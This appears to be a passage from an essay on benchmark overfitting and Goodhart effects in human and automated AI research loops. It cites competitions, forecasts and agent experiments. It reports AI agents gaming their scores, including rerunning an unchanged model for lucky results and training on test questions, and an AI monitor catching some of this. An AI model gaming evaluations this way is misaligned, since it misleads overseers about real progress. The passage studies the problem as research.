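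Forecasting the news is another test without stored answers, since the events haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional forecasters. The programs trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 they trailed by 0.26 points, a gap well within what chance could produce. Four of the ten professionals each still beat every individual program.

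### Forecasts that were too low

Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little of AI. If benchmark scores had been rising mostly because of leaks and shortcuts, people who trusted them should have expected too much. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

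Progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, was much faster than forecast. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says one mistake was expecting scores to rise by a steady number of points. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so early gains on a hard benchmark look less important than they are.

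Low forecasts of benchmark scores don't prove that the scores measured anything useful, but results on open problems are better evidence. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and gave AI only a 7% chance of a result like the Navier–Stokes one by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a result was about 2054. It came in the same month that AI reached 94% on FrontierMath. The skill that the benchmark measured carried over to new mathematics, though we can't tell from the timing whether competition on FrontierMath helped produce it.

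Revenue also beat the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers were evidently finding uses for the models, as field studies of programmers also suggest. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by then.

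## What the cases share, and how human and automated loops differ

The cases differ in who competed, what the test was and why scores overstated ability.

| Case | Who proposes changes | Test | Attempts | Did rankings hold on new data? | Did gains reach other tasks? | Main source of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Many teams | Public and hidden parts, often thousands of examples | 1,000 to 35,000 per accuracy contest | Scores mostly held, close ranks moved | Not studied | Best of many noisy scores |
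| CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Researchers worldwide | 10,000 and 50,000 images, labels public | Uncounted | Yes | Yes on web images, weakly on practical ones | Shortcuts, unusually typical pictures |
| GLUE | Universities and companies | Nine tests, 146 to 391,000 examples, some answers secret | Uncounted | No rebuilt test | Yes | Clues in the wording of questions |
| GSM8K | Mostly AI companies | Public problems and answers | Uncounted | Partly: some models lost 8 points, others none | Partly | Leaked questions, practice on similar ones |
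| Chatbot Arena | Mostly AI companies | New questions from visitors | Up to 27 private variants from one company | Unclear for close scores | Unclear | Publishing only the best variant |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mostly AI companies | 500 public tasks | Uncounted | Not tested | Partly | Tests that ignore code quality, leaked fixes |
| Autoresearch | One agent | One validation score | 700 in two days | Not tested | Yes, to a larger model | Keeping lucky changes |
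| PostTrainBench | One agent per run | Seven public benchmarks | Ten hours per run | Not tested | Not tested | Training on test questions |
| Anthropic, weak-to-strong | Nine agents | Hidden labels, unlimited scoring | 800 agent-hours | Not tested | Yes on math, partly on code, not measurably in production | Regularities in the data |
| Anthropic, ten faults | Five agents per fault | Three to five benchmarks, plus one held out | About 150 scored methods per fault | Winners beat the untrained model | Yes, to audits and larger models | Excessive refusal, best of many noisy scores |

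Reusing a test did much less harm than it could have in theory. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the evidence for this from ImageNet and Kaggle deeply surprising. It also says that public Kaggle scores predicted the ranking on private data. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because Roelofs and colleagues compared scores, not ranks.

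Narrow tests, leaked questions and selective reporting did more damage. Freiesleben and Zezulka's account of benchmark inferences helps explain why these problems need different remedies. They write such an inference as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M supports a claim I only together with assumptions A. Reuse threatens the assumption that the test is independent of the model, and a larger or secret test protects that assumption. But a claim that a model can do useful programming also assumes that the test covers what useful programming requires, and making the same test larger or more secret doesn't improve its coverage.

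Nobody counted the attempts in the human cases other than Kaggle, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how fast inflation grows with the number of attempts.

### What corrected the human loop from outside

A loop that keeps only the changes that raise its score can't detect when the score has stopped reflecting the ability people want. Suppose each change affects both a measured score and an unmeasured ability. Suppose also that the two effects are jointly normal across changes, with mean zero, equal variance and correlation r. Changes that raise the score by 10 points then raise the ability by 10r points on average. If r is 0.3, the ability rises by an average of 3 points, and if r is negative, it falls on average.

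In the human loop, other people kept testing abilities that a given leaderboard didn't measure. Researchers worked on many benchmarks at once, so a method that helped on only one had few uses. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a common routine in which researchers searched for network designs on CIFAR-10 and then tried the promising ones on ImageNet. The second test removed designs that suited only the smaller benchmark.

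Diagnostic sets such as HANS exposed shortcuts that the leaderboards rewarded. When a test saturated or turned out to be faulty, people replaced it, as they did with GLUE and SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers also dropped methods that failed on their own problems, since keeping them would waste time or money. This is the least documented correction, because people seldom announce that they have given up on a method. The indirect evidence is that the most widely used transformers included few of the published modifications, and that Netflix never put its winning entry into service.

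These corrections could be slow. Metric learning went years without a fair comparison of its methods.

### Hardt's explanation for reliable rankings

Statisticians advise against using a test set until a model is finished, but machine learning researchers put theirs online and used them thousands of times. Hardt argues that benchmarks worked without a theory to justify them, and that their main scientific product is rankings, because scores rarely carry over even between similar datasets.

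*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt's textbook with Benjamin Recht, attributes part of this success to two habits of researchers. They use similar models, which also helps explain the Kaggle results. They also care mostly about whether a change beat the previous best, because record scores are easier to publish. The textbook calls this second habit the leaderboard principle.

The error bound for Kaggle submissions shows how much the leaderboard principle could matter. Suppose someone tests 700 changes, one after another, on 10,000 questions. As before, the bound depends on how many different models the results could have led to.

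| What guides the next change | Possible models | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| The exact scores | About 10,001⁶⁹⁹ | 57 points |
| Only whether each change set a record | About 2⁷⁰⁰ | 16 points |
| Only whether each change set a record, with at most 20 records | About 2¹³³ | 7 points |

The bound in the last row is lower because most of the 700 results are the same uninformative "no". Real inflation was far below all three bounds, and Hardt and Recht don't think these habits explain everything. But the calculation supports the idea that the often-criticized preference for record scores also limited how much researchers learned about the test set.

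Other norms have been less helpful. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) notes that good methods for comparing noisy results have existed for nearly two decades, yet most benchmarks still don't report statistical significance. It cites a finding that standard methods could not pick a winner in half of the comparisons between neural networks for language tasks. Adding error bars requires no new experiments, so the paper attributes the omission to institutions rather than a lack of technique. The field's norms thus kept rankings reliable when models clearly differed, but let researchers claim wins when the results were tied.

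Hardt attributes the past success of benchmarks mostly to "sheer luck" and doubts that it will last. If the success instead came from researchers' habits, it might not carry over to agents, which may have different habits.

### What an automated loop keeps and loses

Agents can make many more attempts than human teams. At autoresearch's pace of 12 experiments an hour, one GPU would run about 105,000 in a year, three times the total submissions to the busiest accuracy contest in the Kaggle study. So far this advantage is mostly potential. None of the automated loops described here is known to have exceeded the ratio in Kaggle's speech contest, which had almost eight submissions for every public test example.

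Designers can build the leaderboard principle into an automated loop. Autoresearch already keeps only improvements, but its agent also receives the exact scores. The lower bounds in the table would apply only if the system withheld those scores. Withholding them should do little harm to the agent's performance, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well without exact scores.

Agents also tend to settle on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues found that 95% of the methods against power seeking trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, they sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety as entropy, which would be 3 bits if all eight were equally common. In the second half of the runs it was about 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally common families. Across the ten faults, benchmark scores kept rising even though variety stayed flat or fell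 slightly.

Similarity is more worrying when agents check one another's work. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing a mistake, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. Ten copies of one model may all miss the same mistakes, which would make them no better than one reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that agents' errors will be systematic and harder to find than those in human research, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

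Sharing results may help agents, as it helps people. On sycophancy, five agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not. Agents without internet access closed 29.4% when given a prepared survey of published research and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these differences.

An automated loop can log every failure, which the human loop never did. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its score, and could not revise the description afterward. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 recorded methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. A person who did this privately would leave no trace in the published record. The monitor may have missed some cheating, and Chen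 and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People can also score an automated loop on many hidden benchmarks, but they need a sound way to combine the results. Hardt warns that adding weak models to a benchmark with many tasks can change the order of the top models. Suppose model A beats model B by a wide margin on one task and narrowly loses on two others. B then has the better average rank. If two weak models score between A and B on the first task and come last on the others, B drops to fourth on the first task, and A takes the lead. Chen and colleagues' geometric mean avoids this problem because a method's score doesn't depend on its competitors.

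Independent users are harder to replace, because the only users in a closed loop may be the next round of agents. By contrast, Karpathy tried the agent's changes on a larger model, and the Quran program went into an app where its mistakes would affect real users.

Agents' advantage in number of attempts also shrinks on problems where results take longer. With 30-minute training runs, five agents could produce about 150 scored methods in two days. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for two days, each agent would get one attempt in that time. Chen and colleagues expect this to slow alignment research more than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

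### Would an isolated loop improve only at its tests?

Many people expect that once AI can do all AI research, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will soon follow. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disagrees, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems get good at most tasks only by practicing them.
2. For most tasks, companies have text about the work but no record of the work itself, and learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if there is none.
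3. Simulations can't fill the gap, because agents could not tell whether they were really improving, and because some of the necessary information doesn't exist until customers or voters make their choices.
4. Broad ability will therefore come from using AI throughout the economy, and an isolated loop would improve only at its own tests.

Several cases support the claim about practice. Newer models lost their lead on GSM8K once older ones had done the same exercises. Reed cites Mechanize, a company whose engineers spend about a week building a training task to fix a single observed failure. But gains have transferred to tasks that nobody practiced. Pretraining on ordinary text raised scores on HANS as well as GLUE. Reed wrote in May 2026 that there was no compelling evidence of similar breadth from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.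 AI has since solved open mathematical problems, which is evidence of some breadth, though only in a field where computers can check the work.

Reed compares learning most jobs from text to learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code in the training data is the work itself. Reed admits that the claim that other jobs lack data is partly a guess. When a good test exists, less data may be needed than it seems. The best training set for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples, while the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model with broader aims, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for a comparable stage of training. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, 74% of the agents' methods used text that the small model had written itself. The agents still needed tests built by people to find out which methods worked.

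Reed argues that agents can't judge their own progress, citing the finding that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Reed concludes that scores can rise without more fixes being good enough to merge. But in METR's data, the share of issues with an acceptable fix also rose, by about 18 percentage points a year.

The argument about customers and voters is the most speculative, and Reed says so. It fits running a company better than curing Alzheimer's disease, another of Reed's examples. Whether a drug works doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but somebody must still test it on patients, so that loop also needs information from outside the data center.

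An isolated loop might instead invent a system that learns new jobs quickly once people use it. Reed doubts that agents could recognize a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to try it on. However, the transformer first succeeded at translation and then became the basis of models for many other tasks. Designs that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on other web images, though much less reliably on medical scans and other practical images. Researchers can therefore identify some good learning methods using a narrow set of problems, but probably not all of them.

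### Tests that improve with the agents

Reed assumes that an isolated loop would be stuck with poor tests. One remedy is to use hidden benchmarks from several sources. The experiments in which agents optimized one benchmark or several suggest that this helps. A more ambitious remedy is to let AI improve the tests too.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found that their self-improving agents stalled under a fixed evaluation because the candidates eventually all scored about the same. They therefore built a system that also evolves better AI evaluators, but keeps them fixed while the agents compete. At each checkpoint, the system compares each evaluator with challengers on real examples with known answers, and replaces it only if a challenger is clearly more accurate. After a replacement, it erases the old evaluator's scores, since the new one might have judged the same work differently. The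 gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which limits the amount of rescoring.

In an early test, agents wrote research papers for a panel of four AI reviewers. The panel accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers, compared with 21.8% from a system with a fixed evaluator and a similar computing budget. One reviewer came from the new system. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates were 42% and 26%. The results don't show whether human readers would agree. On mathematical proofs, the improvement was smaller and took longer runs, and a hand-designed system still produced more proofs with full marks.

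The known answers stop the evaluators from drifting but also limit them to what those answers can measure, as Iacob and colleagues acknowledge. This approach can therefore get more out of outside information, but it still needs that information.

### Is test design the new bottleneck?

Researchers at Anthropic concluded from the weak-to-strong study that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They consider automated research already practical for problems where results can be scored, and say that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could extend it to problems where they can't.

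Chen and colleagues make a similar point about new or rare faults, which have no benchmark for agents to optimize. They suggest training models to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have, and building tools that turn a few examples of a new fault into a test.

A related argument is that AI companies make the fastest progress on whatever is easy to measure. Exam questions have clear answers, while judgment about what matters in a messy project doesn't, so forecasts based on benchmarks will be too optimistic about the parts of a job that are hard to measure. Held-out benchmarks don't fully resolve this problem, because they too contain only what somebody managed to turn into a benchmark.

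Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the trend across many of them. This works when the flaws are unrelated. If 25 benchmarks are each typically wrong by 10 points in random directions, their average is typically wrong by 2. But if all 25 favor tasks that are easy to measure, averaging leaves that bias unchanged. Work that clients or colleagues must judge is better evidence. Performance on such work has also improved, as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index show, but from a much lower level than benchmark scores suggest.

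### Predictions for automated loops

| If... | Then expect... | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents optimize one narrow benchmark | Much of the gain will not carry over to benchmarks from other sources | In repeated runs, the winners do as well on unseen benchmarks as methods optimized on several |
| Agents learn only whether they have set a record on a large hidden test | Rankings will hold on new questions of the same kind, even after 100,000 attempts | Later methods lose their lead on new questions |
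| Agents optimize several dissimilar benchmarks, with strict checks for side effects | More of the gain will reach held-out benchmarks and audits | Adding benchmarks makes no difference in repeated runs |
| A loop has no users and no new data from outside | It will improve faster at work that computers can check than at work that people must judge | Clients who don't know which version they are judging find equally large gains in both |
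| Test design is the bottleneck | Better tests will help more than additional agents | Adding agents keeps improving independent audit results while the tests stay the same |

The prediction about single benchmarks rests on only four teams of agents, and one of their methods carried over to an unseen benchmark. The prediction about large hidden tests extrapolates from human results to more attempts than anyone made in the Kaggle study.

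The prediction about isolated loops is the hardest to test, because AI companies already learn from their customers. A company could freeze its outside data, let agents improve a model for several months, and then ask clients to compare the old and new versions on jobs that were not used as tests. If the new version were much better at those jobs, that would be strong evidence against Reed's argument.
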